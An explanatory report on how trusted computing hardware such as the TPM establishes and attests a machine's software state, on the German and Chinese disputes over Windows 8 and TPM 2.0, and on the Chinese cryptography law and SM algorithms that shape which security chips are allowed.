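# China's insistence on domestic control of trusted computing hardware

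## Roots of trust and who controls them

Trusted computing is a set of techniques for establishing which software a computer is running and proving it to someone who cannot inspect the machine. They start from a root of trust, which is hardware or firmware that people must trust without further proof because every later security check depends on it. The best-known example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip specified by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body founded mainly by American firms. Every Windows 11 PC contains a TPM or an equivalent inside another chip.

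China has treated the trusted computing chip as a matter of national security. It restricted the foreign version and wrote its own standards for the same job. A Chinese company also adapted a processor licensed from the American firm AMD to use Chinese cryptography. The aim is for the state or its firms to control some or all of the algorithms, keys, firmware signatures, chip design and manufacturing.

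### From the power button to a signed report

When a server powers on, its processor resets to a known state and runs the instructions at one fixed location. As Weinhold explains in *Trusted Computing*, a lecture at TU Dresden, those instructions are a small boot block in read-only memory. The boot block initialises the TPM, computes a hash of the rest of the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and hands control to the firmware. A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file so that any change to the file gives a different number. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this calculation a measurement in its report *Hardware-Enabled Security*, and applies the term to configuration files as well as programs.

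The firmware then measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. Engineers call the sequence a chain of trust. Each measurement goes into a register inside the TPM. Software on the server cannot write a value of its choice there; it can only extend the register, and the TPM then computes a new value from the old one:

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ m₁)

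R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂)

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins two numbers end to end, R₀ is the register's value at reset, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the measurements of firmware, bootloader and kernel. The final value depends on all three programs and on their order, so one small register can represent a boot sequence of any length.

Suppose an intruder has altered the bootloader. The firmware records the altered measurement, m₂′, before the intruder's code runs. After that, the intruder can add values to the register but cannot remove one without restarting the machine. To restore the register's clean value, the intruder would need some m₃′ for which H(H(R₁ ‖ m₂′) ‖ m₃′) = R₃, and with a sound hash function nobody can find one in practice. The server also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements, which needs no special protection because anyone can recompute the register from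 it and check whether the two match.

The last step is attestation, in which the root of trust signs a report of which software the machine has loaded. A remote checker sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the register's value so that an old report cannot be reused. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) restricts the signing key to data that the TPM itself has processed. Genuine reports begin with a fixed marker value, and the TPM will not use the key to sign outside data that begins with that value. Without this rule, the server's operator could write a false report and have the TPM sign it.

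Anyone can create a signing key, however, so the checker needs evidence that this one is inside a real TPM. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key that proves the chip is genuine. The manufacturer normally generates this key in the factory and signs a certificate for it. A certificate authority can then encrypt a challenge that only the holder of the endorsement key can decrypt. If the authority receives the right answer, and the chip has confirmed that the signing key is also loaded on it, the authority certifies the signing key.

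Nothing in this sequence stops a bad program from running. The TPM is a passive device that stores what other components send it, and the Trusted Computing Group accepts that a machine may enter an insecure state as long as it reports that state accurately. Secure boot is a separate technique. Kunpeng's *Trusted Computing Framework*, which covers Huawei's server processors, explains that secure boot authenticates each layer of software from the hardware root, while trusted boot measures each layer for later attestation. The *Trusted Computing* documentation for openEuler, a Linux system that Huawei started, goes further and describes trusted computing as an allowlist under which the system automatically blocks any modified or unrecognised program.

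### What the checker takes on faith

The Trusted Computing Group defines three roots of trust. The root of trust for measurement, usually the main processor running the boot block, computes the first hashes. The root of trust for storage keeps the results where other software cannot alter them, and the root of trust for reporting signs them. A TPM provides storage and reporting, but not measurement. A buyer who replaces a foreign TPM with its Chinese counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), therefore still depends for measurement on whoever made the processor and its boot code.

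Weinhold illustrates the value of a report with a relay server that hides where internet traffic comes from. A user who wants to know whether the relay's operator is spying cannot find out by asking, because an honest operator and a dishonest one will both answer no. Attestation lets the user check which software the relay is running. In the lecture, the register holds 4490EF83 when the relay runs on the small operating system that the user expects, and AFC937A0 when it runs on a large conventional one.

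If 4490EF83 comes back with a good signature, the user knows that a chip with a certified key holds exactly the value that the expected software would produce. That software may still have faults, since a hash identifies a program but does not show whether it works correctly. The machine's state may also have changed since the chip signed the value. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) warns that evidence goes stale as soon as someone updates the software it describes. The signature also does not show that the chip is attached to the processor in question, but the computer's manufacturer can supply a second certificate for that.

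The most important gap is at the lowest level, in the boot block. A corrupt boot block could send the TPM the measurement of approved firmware and then start different firmware. That firmware could then record the expected values for the bootloader and kernel, and the register would still end at 4490EF83. The Trusted Computing Group says roots of trust "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". A root cannot produce meaningful evidence about itself, so someone else has to vouch for it.

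In practice, the party that must be trusted is the manufacturer. A TPM's certificate may identify its manufacturer and the level of evaluation the chip has passed, but that evaluation rests on the judgement of outside experts. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the internet engineers' general model of attestation, in which the checker similarly decides to trust a manufacturer and stores its key to put that decision into effect. A NIST practice guide on confirming that newly delivered computers are genuine also relies on information that the vendor has stored in each device. These checks can show that a product is what its manufacturer made, but they offer little to someone who is worried about the manufacturer itself.

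### Five questions about control

"The maker" is shorthand for several parties, each with a different power over the chip: those who choose the algorithms, issue the keys, sign the firmware, own the design, and manufacture the chip. The harms described here are possible because of how the components work. That possibility is not evidence that any of these parties has caused harm.

A TPM may use any public-key algorithm to which the Trusted Computing Group has assigned an identifier, so the choice of algorithms begins in that group's committees. An outside government can reasonably look at who sits on them. Ten people from eight organisations, including AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, contributed to the group's 2025 attestation framework, and none of the eight organisations is based in mainland China. Outside bodies also take part. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page records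 that a joint committee of the two main international standards bodies approved the TPM specification as an international standard in 2015. Governments have a say too, since TPMs support algorithms that NIST has approved. Someone who promoted an algorithm while knowing of a hidden weakness in it might be able to forge attestation reports, or build a malicious program with the same hash as an approved one, on every machine that used the algorithm and without touching any of them. Public scrutiny offers some defence, because algorithms are usually published and cryptographers everywhere can search them for weaknesses.

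Outsiders can examine much less about the keys, which chip makers issue. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese manufacturer, publishes a chain of certificates that customers can use to confirm that a TPM is one of its own. STMicroelectronics' *ST Trusted Platform Module (TPM) endorsement key (EK) certificates* describes root certificates signed by an outside authority, GlobalSign. A TPM derives its endorsement key from a secret seed, so a factory that kept a copy of the seed could recreate the key in ordinary software and issue convincing reports for a machine that was running different software or did not exist. An issuer could also certify a counterfeit chip. Because a unique key identifies a machine wherever its owner uses it, the Trusted Computing Group encourages restrictions on the endorsement key to protect privacy.

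Owners can take some of this power back from manufacturers. Weinhold notes that a company can create new endorsement keys, and Birkholz and colleagues describe owners who run their own endorser, which vouches only for devices they own. This works well when the owner is also the checker, but an outside checker gains nothing because it must trust the owner instead of the manufacturer.

The power to sign firmware lasts longer than the others because it continues after the sale. Manufacturers replace firmware, the software stored inside a component, to repair faults. *Secure Boot*, a design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, requires each server component to hold a public key securely, verify its firmware's signature against that key, and have a way to revoke firmware signed earlier. These are sensible protections against intruders, but they also let whoever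 holds the matching private key change what the component does, years later and perhaps from another country, and the component will accept the change as authentic. The signer could also withhold a repair or revoke firmware that the owner still needs.

The owner of a security chip's design knows what the chip contains beyond its standard functions. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers add their own commands, with their own interface, and recommends that evaluators examine them. An undocumented command that released private keys would be a back door, a hidden means of access or control put in or left in by someone who makes or maintains a product. Evaluators with the full design have some chance of finding it, but a customer with only the finished chip has very little. The design's owner can also refuse to grant or renew a licence. A TPM can also be code that runs in a special mode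 of the main processor, in which case the processor's designer controls the root of trust too.

Finally, the factory could, without the designer's knowledge, alter a circuit or copy secrets as they go into the chip. NIST lists the physical replacement of hardware or firmware with malicious versions among the threats to data centres. A factory, or the government with authority over it, can also simply stop deliveries.

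A country may hold some of these powers without the others. Using Chinese algorithms in a foreign-designed chip protects against hidden weaknesses in foreign algorithms, but the chip could still contain a hidden command that reads out the keys. If a chip is designed in China but made abroad, its manufacturing remains outside Chinese control. Calling a product "domestic" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which of the five questions the word refers to.

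### Why a state asks

Several authorities oversee roots of trust in China. The State Cryptography Administration regulates cryptography, including algorithms and products. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the cybersecurity reviews that can keep a product out of critical networks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes technical standards, including those for trusted computing.

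A company buying servers mostly fears criminals, and so does its supplier. The supplier also has a reputation to protect and a contract that a court can enforce, so trusting it is usually reasonable, and designing a chip in-house would cost the company far more than the remaining risk. A state with a capable adversary faces a different risk because the adversary may be the supplier's own government, with legal power to demand the firm's help and keep the demand secret. One signing key may give access to banks, ministries and power grids at the same time, and an attacker can leave it unused for years until a crisis. Even if the chance of this is small, the possible loss is far larger than a company's, and the state would have no legal recourse.

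However, domestic control only changes whom users have to trust. A Chinese bank cannot detect misbehaviour in a Chinese root of trust any more easily than in a foreign one, and it now depends on a Chinese manufacturer and the authorities with power over that manufacturer. The chip may also be worse if fewer outside experts have examined it.

The same difficulty arises when two states want to check each other's AI computing, for instance to confirm that neither is training a model larger than an agreement allows. In ordinary attestation, the checker and the machine's owner can usually find a manufacturer that both accept, but rival states may not be able to. Birkholz and colleagues point out that someone who physically holds a device can attack it in several ways, and the inspected state would hold the device in its own data centre. Its rival would have little reason to believe the reports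 if the inspected state also supplied the root of trust. But if the rival supplied it, the inspected state would be installing a part whose misbehaviour it could not detect in some of its most sensitive computers.

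## Finding out what a state objects to: Windows 8 and TPM 2.0 in Germany and China

Anyone who wants a government to accept a root of trust first needs to know which powers that government refuses to leave with a foreign supplier. Two disputes over Windows 8, which Microsoft released in October 2012, help to show this. German officials criticised the way Windows 8 worked with version 2.0 of the TPM, and published their reasons and requirements. China barred Windows 8 from new government computers in 2014 and explained very little. The evidence that the ban was a response to the German dispute is weak.

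### Germany's position in 2012

Germany's information security office (BSI) set up a project group of 17 people in August 2002 to follow the TPM and Palladium, a Microsoft plan for hardware-based security, according to a government answer in the records of the Bundestag, the German parliament. German concern therefore began more than a decade before June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the scale of the agency's surveillance.

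The German Federal Government set out its position in the *Federal Government White Paper on Trusted Computing and Secure Boot* (2012). The paper is dated August 2012, but the interior ministry did not publish it until 19 November, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2012).

In the paper, the government supported the use of trusted computing in industry, public administration and private homes, based on the Trusted Computing Group's standards, as long as products met certain criteria. The main criterion was that the owner of a device should have complete control over its trusted computing functions. These had to be off on delivery, so that the owner could decide whether to turn them on (opt-in). The owner also had to be able to turn them off again later without disturbing other hardware and software (opt-out). An owner could hand control to the manufacturer, but only after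 giving informed consent.

The government went further for public administration and national security, where it wanted the owner to have sole control. It ruled out any arrangement that would force an authority to give up "even partial control" to third parties outside the administration's sphere of influence.

In July 2013 the FSFE's German coordinator wrote to a federal minister that he had so far seen no reaction from manufacturers (Kirschner 2013).

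### What Zeit Online reported and what the BSI said

On 20 August 2013 Zeit Online, the website of the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit*, published an article by Patrick Beuth. Its headline was that the federal government was warning about Windows 8. Beuth, who had seen internal government documents, reported that federal IT experts believed Windows 8 contained a back door that nobody could close, and that it might let Microsoft, and therefore the NSA, control any computer remotely. A forum user, ^rooker, kept a copy of the article's original text in *Die Zeit about Windows8*.

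The passages he quoted from an economics ministry paper are more restrained. The ministry wrote in early 2012 that the loss of full control over information technology meant that confidentiality and integrity were no longer guaranteed. It concluded that trusted computing "in this form" was unacceptable for the federal administration and for operators of critical infrastructure. Its objection concerns who controls the machine, and the quoted passages mention neither a back door nor the NSA. The ministry wrote them before the government had settled its position paper and before Windows 8 was on sale.

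The BSI responded on 21 August that it "warns neither the public, German companies nor the federal administration" against using Windows 8 (translated from the German wording in a mailing-list discussion started by Chris, 2013). It did see "some critical aspects" in certain uses of the system on hardware with a TPM 2.0. Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013) translates the main criticism as "a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware used". The BSI thought this created new risks, especially for the federal administration and critical infrastructure.

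It described two kinds of harm. Unintentional errors could leave hardware and software permanently unusable, and third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage. However, as Reuters pointed out in *Windows 8 PCs vulnerable to cyber threats, warns German agency* (2013), the BSI did not specify how the loss of control would happen. It also accepted that Windows 8 with a TPM could make people safer if they cannot or do not want to look after their own systems and trust the manufacturer to do it.

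Some coverage lost these distinctions. Wolf Street's *German Gov. CONFIRMS* translated long passages of the statement but then claimed that the BSI had warned the federal administration not to use Windows 8 with TPM 2.0. The BSI had described risks in that combination and said it was working with manufacturers on solutions. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2013), a daily summary by Austria's computer emergency team, was closer to the text, reporting that the BSI had no fundamental security objection to Windows 8 or trusted computing. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Seeks Calm On German Security Panic Over Windows 8* also noted that the German government had never said there was a back door.

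Microsoft told Redmondmag that most people accept default settings, so requiring them to turn the TPM on themselves would leave them less secure. It called government policies with that result "ill-advised". It said PC makers could turn off the TPM in machines with x86 processors, the type found in most PCs, and customers could buy these machines if they were willing to lose the security features. Users could also clear the chip so that another operating system could take control of it.

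Microsoft also obtained a preliminary injunction against Zeit Online, which had taken the article down by 28 August. The article later reappeared under a milder headline about federal agencies seeing risks in using Windows 8. WBS.LEGAL's *Windows 8 Microsoft seeks injunction against Zeit Online* reported that the newspaper intended to fight the injunction. The changes to the headline and opening lines concerned what the government had said, and are little evidence of what the chip could do.

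Microsoft's argument about defaults is persuasive for households, as the BSI had more or less conceded, but much weaker for a ministry with its own security staff. The German government wanted the owner to decide, while Microsoft offered a choice that depended on what PC makers were willing to sell.

Its assurance about other operating systems also had limits. BSI's later study of Windows 10, *SiSyPHuS Win10*, found that a TPM owner password set in Linux could not then be used in Windows. Windows does not treat a TPM as trustworthy if another operating system has taken ownership of it. An owner can clear the chip and start again, but this falls short of the complete control that the German government had asked for.

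### Was there a back door?

The TPM is a passive chip. It has no network connection of its own and cannot start a program or search a disk. *Vertrauenswürdige Systemumgebungen* ("trustworthy system environments"), an older German study of the TPM's predecessor, likewise says that the hardware does not itself intervene in what the computer does, and that the operating system determines whether the dangers arise.

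Microsoft writes Windows and distributes updates that run with full privileges, so it already has the technical means to control a Windows PC remotely, with or without a TPM. Beuth described updates as the way Microsoft could change a computer remotely. The remote control in his article is therefore a reason to worry more about Windows, or any operating system whose maker can update it, than about TPM 2.0.

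The TPM can make access to data depend on which software is running. A program can have the chip seal a key, which means the chip encrypts the key and releases it only when its registers hold particular values. Suppose a ministry seals its computers' disk keys this way and a firmware update then changes the first measurement in the boot sequence. The register ends at a different value, the TPM withholds the key, and the computer cannot open its disk until someone enters a recovery key, so the ministry loses the data if nobody kept one.

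The BSI did not describe this case, but it shows how a mistake could disable many computers at once. Anyone able to send out a harmful update could do the same on purpose. Neither requires a hidden function, and both threaten the computers' availability more than the secrecy of their data.

Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8* reported a suggestion by Rüdiger Weis, a professor in Berlin, that someone could intercept TPM keys in China, where the chips were made. The magazine inferred that users might be handing the entire contents of their computers to the NSA, the Chinese authorities or both. A copied endorsement key would let someone forge attestation reports but would not be enough to read the disk. In TPM 2.0, the keys that protect stored data come from a separate seed, which the chip replaces with a new random one whenever someone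 clears the TPM.

The magazine also repeated the Zeit article's report that German officials had tried and failed to influence the design of TPM 2.0, and that somebody had said "The NSA agrees" at a meeting between the Trusted Computing Group and interested parties. The remark is second-hand. Even if it is accurate, the NSA also protects American government systems, so it would have an ordinary reason to support a security chip.

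The public case in 2013 that TPMs contained a back door rested on what the technology might allow and on what Snowden had revealed about American surveillance. Nobody in the dispute produced a hidden command, a copied key or a computer that an intruder had entered through its TPM, though this does not prove that every TPM is free of back doors.

TPM 2.0 did differ from version 1.2, however. Microsoft told Redmondmag that the new chip was designed "to be on by default with no user interaction required", partly because of lessons from version 1.2. The Trusted Computing Group advertised that Windows Server 2012 would set up and manage the chip automatically. Version 2.0 could also support more algorithms, including Chinese ones. 3DCenter's *Trusted Computing ist ab 2015 Pflicht für neue PCs mit Windows 8.1* (2013) reported that new PCs with Windows 8.1 would need a TPM 2.0 chip from 2015.

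There was disagreement over whether owners could still switch the chip off. Beuth wrote that complete deactivation would no longer be possible. The Trusted Computing Group replied that its specifications had always included both opt-in and opt-out. Both statements could be true, because owners can use an option in a specification only if the PC maker gives them a way to do so. Still, the German government had asked for a chip that was off on delivery, and Microsoft was defending one that was on by default.

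Microsoft has since made TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11, and it ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, according to Muratovic's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 in Cyber-Sicherheit, Anwendung und Kritik* (2026). Six months earlier, the BSI advised people still using Windows 10 to upgrade or switch to a different operating system, according to heise online's *BSI gives tips on the end of support for Windows 10* (2025). The BSI would hardly have recommended upgrading if it believed that TPM 2.0 contained a back door.

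### China's notice of May 2014

On 16 May 2014 China's Central Government Procurement Center posted a notice about purchases of energy-saving products. The Georgia Straight's *Homeless in Vancouver* translates the fifth item on its list as a rule that computer products "are not allowed to install Windows 8 operating system". The rule covered desktops, laptops and tablets. China Daily's *China's Windows 8 ban catches Microsoft off guard* (2014) reported that the notice gave no explanation and described the connection between Windows 8 and saving energy as unclear.

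Four days later, Xinhua's *China excludes Windows 8 from government computers* (2014) described the ban as a way to ensure computer security after Microsoft ended support for Windows XP on 8 April. Most government computers ran XP, and the state news agency put XP's share of the Chinese market at 70 percent. The ban applied only to new computers for central state organs, not to the consumer market.

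The XP explanation makes some sense. Microsoft had just shown that a foreign company could decide when millions of Chinese computers would stop receiving free security updates. According to China Daily, some customers, including the British and Dutch governments, were paying for extended support. A government that disliked this dependence had a good reason not to deepen it. But the same argument applies to every version of Windows, and TechCentral.ie's *China retaliates, nixes Windows 8 on government PCs* noted that Xinhua had said nothing about Windows 7. A Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360, *China bans use of Microsoft Windows 8 on government computers*, added that neither the government nor Xinhua had explained how the ban would improve security.

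TechCentral.ie also quoted Michael Silver, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who brought up the American charges against five Chinese military hackers. The timing does not support the idea that the ban was retaliation, because the US Department of Justice announced the charges on 19 May, three days after the procurement centre posted its notice. The charges may have influenced the publicity that Xinhua gave the ban on 20 May. Microsoft told Barris (2014, *Windows 8 ban catches Microsoft way off balance*) that the decision was "extremely unexpected", because it had been working with the procurement centre to meet the government's requirements.

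The TPM could have been the real reason for the rule. Windows 8 depended more on the chip than Windows 7 did, which would explain why the centre singled it out, and the German dispute was only nine months old. However, the rule as translated would be an odd way to keep out a chip, because it would exclude a Windows 8 computer with no TPM, while a computer with a TPM could still qualify if it ran a different operating system. Windows 8 was also the version Microsoft was selling at the time, so a government looking for leverage, or for a larger market for Chinese software, might have chosen it for reasons unrelated to its security design.

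At least one prominent Chinese engineer did object to Windows 8 because of trusted computing. Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the best-known advocate of a separate Chinese architecture, later wrote that Microsoft's promotion of a "trusted" Windows 8 after the end of XP support was a serious challenge to China's network security. He also objected to Windows 10 because of its close ties to the TPM. Shen's articles show that the objection existed among senior technical figures in China, but not that the procurement centre acted on it. He was also arguing for a competing system.

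### From a ban to a special edition

Microsoft's next attempt gives a better idea of what Chinese officials wanted. In May 2017 Terry Myerson, who then ran its Windows business, announced a Windows 10 China Government Edition, which Microsoft had developed through a joint venture with the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. It was a modified version of the edition for large companies that let Chinese authorities remove features they did not need, such as Microsoft's online storage service OneDrive, manage updates and telemetry (the data that Windows sends back to Microsoft), and use their own encryption algorithms.

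These changes limited several of a foreign supplier's powers. If the government manages updates and telemetry, Microsoft cannot simply push a change to government computers, and the government can limit what data leaves them. Chinese algorithms remove the need to rely on foreign ones. But Microsoft still wrote the operating system and could decide when to stop fixing it, so the edition did not remove the dependence that Xinhua had described in 2014.

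More recent purchasing rules focus on the processor. The specification for desktop computers that central state organs buy in bulk, *中央国家机关台式计算机批量集中采购配置标准* (2024), lists seven configurations, each with a price limit of 5,000 yuan. Six use processors from the Chinese suppliers Loongson, Phytium, Zhaoxin, Huawei, Hygon and Sunway. The seventh allows Intel or AMD, but an office that chooses it must comply with additional "relevant management requirements".

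### Comparing the requirements

The German paper is close to a checklist for designers. Besides opt-in and opt-out, the German Federal Government wanted owners to have sufficient authority over their own keys. It asked for complete documentation of every function and for standards that anyone could read and use without paying licence fees. In security-critical networks it would accept only TPMs certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, at a level meant to resist attackers of moderate ability. It thought only discrete TPMs, which are separate chips, met this condition at the time. It also wanted other hardware to be unable to influence how the TPM worked.

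| Subject | Germany in 2012 | China from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| State on delivery | Off until the owner turns it on | The 2014 notice excludes Windows 8 altogether |
| Later control | The owner can turn it off without harming other functions | Authorities manage updates and telemetry in the 2017 Windows edition |
| Keys and algorithms | The owner has authority over the keys | Authorities can use their own algorithms in the 2017 edition |
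| Documentation | Complete, with no hidden functions | The 2014 notice does not mention it |
| Supplier | Any supplier whose product meets the criteria | Chinese processors in six of seven configurations in 2024 |

Most of the German requirements describe how a product should behave, so a foreign company can meet them by changing the product. The government also called on German firms to offer products of their own, but it wanted those products to follow the Trusted Computing Group's standards and argued that "going it alone" at national level had little chance of success. It was willing to let the chip be designed and made abroad. Germany must therefore rely on documentation and outside evaluation to detect a hidden function, and neither can guarantee that there isn't one.

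A foreign company cannot satisfy a preference for Chinese suppliers by improving its documentation or adding an off switch. It is also hard to tell from a short purchasing notice whether changing the design would help at all. The 2017 edition of Windows suggests that it sometimes does, since Microsoft kept a way to sell to the Chinese government by giving up control over certain functions. Of its concessions, using Chinese algorithms had the clearest basis in Chinese law.

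## Choosing algorithms and keys that Chinese law allows

Chinese law no longer bans foreign encryption products outright. A company can usually bring a foreign security chip into the country, and no statute forbids the algorithms such chips use. However, operators of important systems must use products that have passed Chinese certification, and a chip without Chinese algorithms may well fail it. Whether a buyer can use a foreign chip therefore depends mostly on which system it goes into.

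### The 1999 regulations

In October 1999 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on commercial cryptography, which protects information that is not a state secret. According to Cloutier and Cohen's *Casting a wide net*, anyone who made, used, sold, imported or exported an item containing encryption without government approval could be fined. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2021) explains that Article 13 required approval for imports and banned all sales of foreign cryptographic products.

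The authorities did not apply this to every computer. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015), a presentation by two members of a testing laboratory, explained that the scheme covered products whose core function was cryptography, such as the TPM. A foreign server could therefore be legal even if the TPM on its circuit board was not.

Foreign companies in China had an exception for products they used themselves. *China Revises Proposals on Regulation of Commercial Encryption*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes a permit for companies with a legitimate business need, as long as the product would not harm China's security. Hardware also needed an import permit. The exception did not help foreign manufacturers that wanted to sell chips to Chinese customers.

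Chinese manufacturers needed permission to make cryptographic products, permission to sell them and a certificate for each product. The State Cryptography Administration tested the products in its own laboratory and issued the certificates. The agency is under both the Communist Party's General Office and the State Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). A panel of eight to ten experts questioned the manufacturer in person, and the whole process took about six months. Products had to use Chinese algorithms, and Li and Liu noted that an ordinary chip running those algorithms in software would not qualify.

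These controls became harder to justify as encryption spread into ordinary business. In September 2017 the State Council abolished the approvals required to make and sell commercial cryptography, and the permits that foreign companies and individuals needed to use it. In December 2017 the State Cryptography Administration repealed its own rules on sale and use. According to the National Law Review, the products still needed approval, and certain kinds of hardware still needed import permits.

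But the 1999 regulations stayed in force until 2023, and lawyers disagreed about what they still prohibited. Zhong Lun's *Highlights of China's Officially Enacted Cryptography Law* warned that businesses still had to use products the State Cryptography Administration had authenticated. Inside Privacy's *China Enacts Encryption Law* argued that the new law had removed most restrictions on using foreign products. The revised regulations of 2023 largely settled this, because they don't ban selling or using foreign products.

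### The Cryptography Law

The current rules are based on the National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in force since 1 January 2020. Article 6 divides cryptography into core, common and commercial. Core cryptography can protect information up to the level of top secret, and common cryptography up to the level below it. Both are themselves state secrets. Commercial cryptography protects information that is not a state secret, so a ministry can use it for any system that holds no state secrets.

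Article 2 defines cryptography as technologies, products and services for "encryption protection and security authentication". An attestation signature authenticates a machine, so a chip that signs reports falls under the law even if it never encrypts anything. It is less clear whether a whole processor counts as a cryptographic product because one small part signs reports, since the law has no equivalent of the old core-function test.

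Several provisions help foreign suppliers. Under Article 21, governments must treat foreign-invested companies equally, and officials may not use administrative means to force anyone to transfer commercial cryptography technology. Under Article 31, officials may not require companies or testing bodies to disclose source code or other proprietary information about cryptography.

The source-code rule restricts government departments, but does not prevent a testing laboratory from asking an applicant for design documents. The *Measures for the Administration of Commercial Cryptography Testing Institutions* (2023) require every such laboratory to have accreditation from the State Cryptography Administration, although foreign-invested companies may apply to run one. The laboratories must keep what they learn confidential, but this may not satisfy a vendor that distrusts a state-accredited laboratory.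 The rule also makes officials less likely to find a hidden function in a foreign product, because they cannot demand its source code.

Certification is voluntary except for products that concern national security, people's livelihood or the public interest. Article 26 requires the authorities to list these products in a catalogue of critical network equipment and specialised security products, and suppliers may sell them only after the products pass testing and certification. Selling a listed product without a certificate can lead to confiscation and a fine of up to three times the illegal gains.

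Article 28 requires import licences for some commercial cryptography that has an encryption function and concerns national security or the public interest. The short list that took effect in January 2021 covers encrypted telephones and fax machines, cipher machines and cards, and devices for virtual private networks, according to KPMG's *New Year Brings New Chinese Trade Controls on Cryptography* (2021). Cipher cards generally need a licence only if they are very fast, for instance if they encrypt more than 10 gigabits or produce more than 50,000 signatures per second.

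Security chips appear only on the export list, so foreign ones can enter China without a licence. A Chinese security chip may need a licence to leave the country if it is very fast or made specifically for a field such as finance or electric power.

Mass consumption products are exempt from both lists. According to Han Kun, the State Cryptography Administration interprets these as products that the public can buy through normal retail channels for personal use and whose cryptographic functions are hard to change. A laptop with a TPM would probably qualify, while a security chip sold in bulk for servers probably would not. The chip needs the exemption only if its type is on the import list.

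### Rules for important systems

The strictest duties fall on operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems in sectors such as telecoms, finance and energy whose failure could do serious harm. The law requires them to use commercial cryptography where other rules call for it, and to have its use assessed. Since 1 July 2023, Article 39 of the revised *Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Cryptography* has required these operators to use certified products. The State Cryptography Administration must also have examined and approved the algorithms, protocols and key management mechanisms they use.

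That article applied only to infrastructure that other laws and rules required to use commercial cryptography. Three agencies dropped this limit from the equivalent article of the *Provisions on the Use of Commercial Cryptography in Critical Information Infrastructure* (2025), in force since 1 August 2025, so the new article covers any commercial cryptography used in critical infrastructure.

The 2025 provisions also require an operator to plan how a system will use cryptography, and the plan must pass an assessment before construction begins. The finished system needs another assessment before it goes into operation and at least one every year afterwards. A new system that fails cannot start running until the operator has corrected it. Operators must also appoint key administrators and check their backgrounds.

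These assessments cover the whole system, whereas certification applies to a product. The *Measures for the Security Assessment of Commercial Cryptography Applications* (2023) define them as tests of whether a system's use of cryptography complies with the rules, works correctly and is effective. A system with a certified chip can therefore still fail its assessment, for example because the operator has configured it badly.

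An operator that uses an uncertified product or an unexamined algorithm first receives a warning and an order to correct the fault. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it is fined between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. The person in charge can also be fined up to 100,000 yuan. Inspectors may not tell operators which supplier or brand to choose.

On 3 July 2026, the central bank and three other financial authorities published a draft on cybersecurity for the whole financial sector. Duan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, describe it as a common minimum that leaves the rules on commercial cryptography in place. A week later, the banking and insurance regulator published its own draft. Mok (2026), in *Measures for the Administration of Cybersecurity in the Banking and Insurance Industries*, says this draft requires operators of critical infrastructure in those industries to focus on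 managing commercial cryptography.

Technical standards are also changing. On 10 February 2026, the standards committee TC260 closed a consultation on security requirements for cryptographic modules, according to Digital Policy Alert. Han Kun's list of new regulations for January 2026 includes a TC260 specification for the security functions of AI accelerator chips.

### SM2, SM3 and SM4

The standards name specific algorithms, but these laws and regulations do not. SM2 covers public-key cryptography, SM3 covers hashing and SM4 covers block encryption. Li and Liu compare each with a Western algorithm of the same size. The last column below shows the larger algorithms that a designer would normally use with a P-384 key.

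| Task | Chinese algorithm | Closest Western equivalent | Larger Western option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing reports | SM2: 256-bit private key, 512-bit public key | ECDSA with P-256: same sizes | ECDSA with P-384: 384-bit private key, 768-bit public key |
| Measuring software | SM3: 256-bit output | SHA-256: 256-bit output | SHA-384: 384-bit output |
| Encrypting data | SM4: 128-bit key | AES-128: 128-bit key | AES-256: 256-bit key |

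P-256 and P-384 are elliptic curves that NIST has standardised, and ECDSA is the usual method of signing with them. The best general attack on a well-chosen curve takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, where n is the length of the private key in bits. That is about 2¹²⁸ steps for SM2 and 2¹⁹² for P-384. Replacing a P-384 key with an SM2 key therefore reduces the theoretical security margin, although 2¹²⁸ steps are far more than any existing computer could perform. China prefers SM2 because of who chose the algorithm and who examines it, not because P-384 is too weak.

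An SM2 signature also has a different form from an ECDSA signature, so a checker whose software supports only ECDSA cannot verify it. To sign a message M, the chip picks a new random number k and computes:

e = H(Z ‖ M)

(x, y) = kG

r = e + x mod n

s = (1 + d)⁻¹(k − rd) mod n

H is the hash function, normally SM3, and Z is a hash of the signer's identity, the curve and the public key. G is a fixed point on the curve, d is the private key, and n is now the number of points that G generates. The signature is the pair (r, s).

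The checker knows the public key P = dG and computes sG + (r + s)P. This equals kG, because s + (r + s)d = s(1 + d) + rd = k. The checker can then read x from the result and confirm that r = e + x, without learning k or d.

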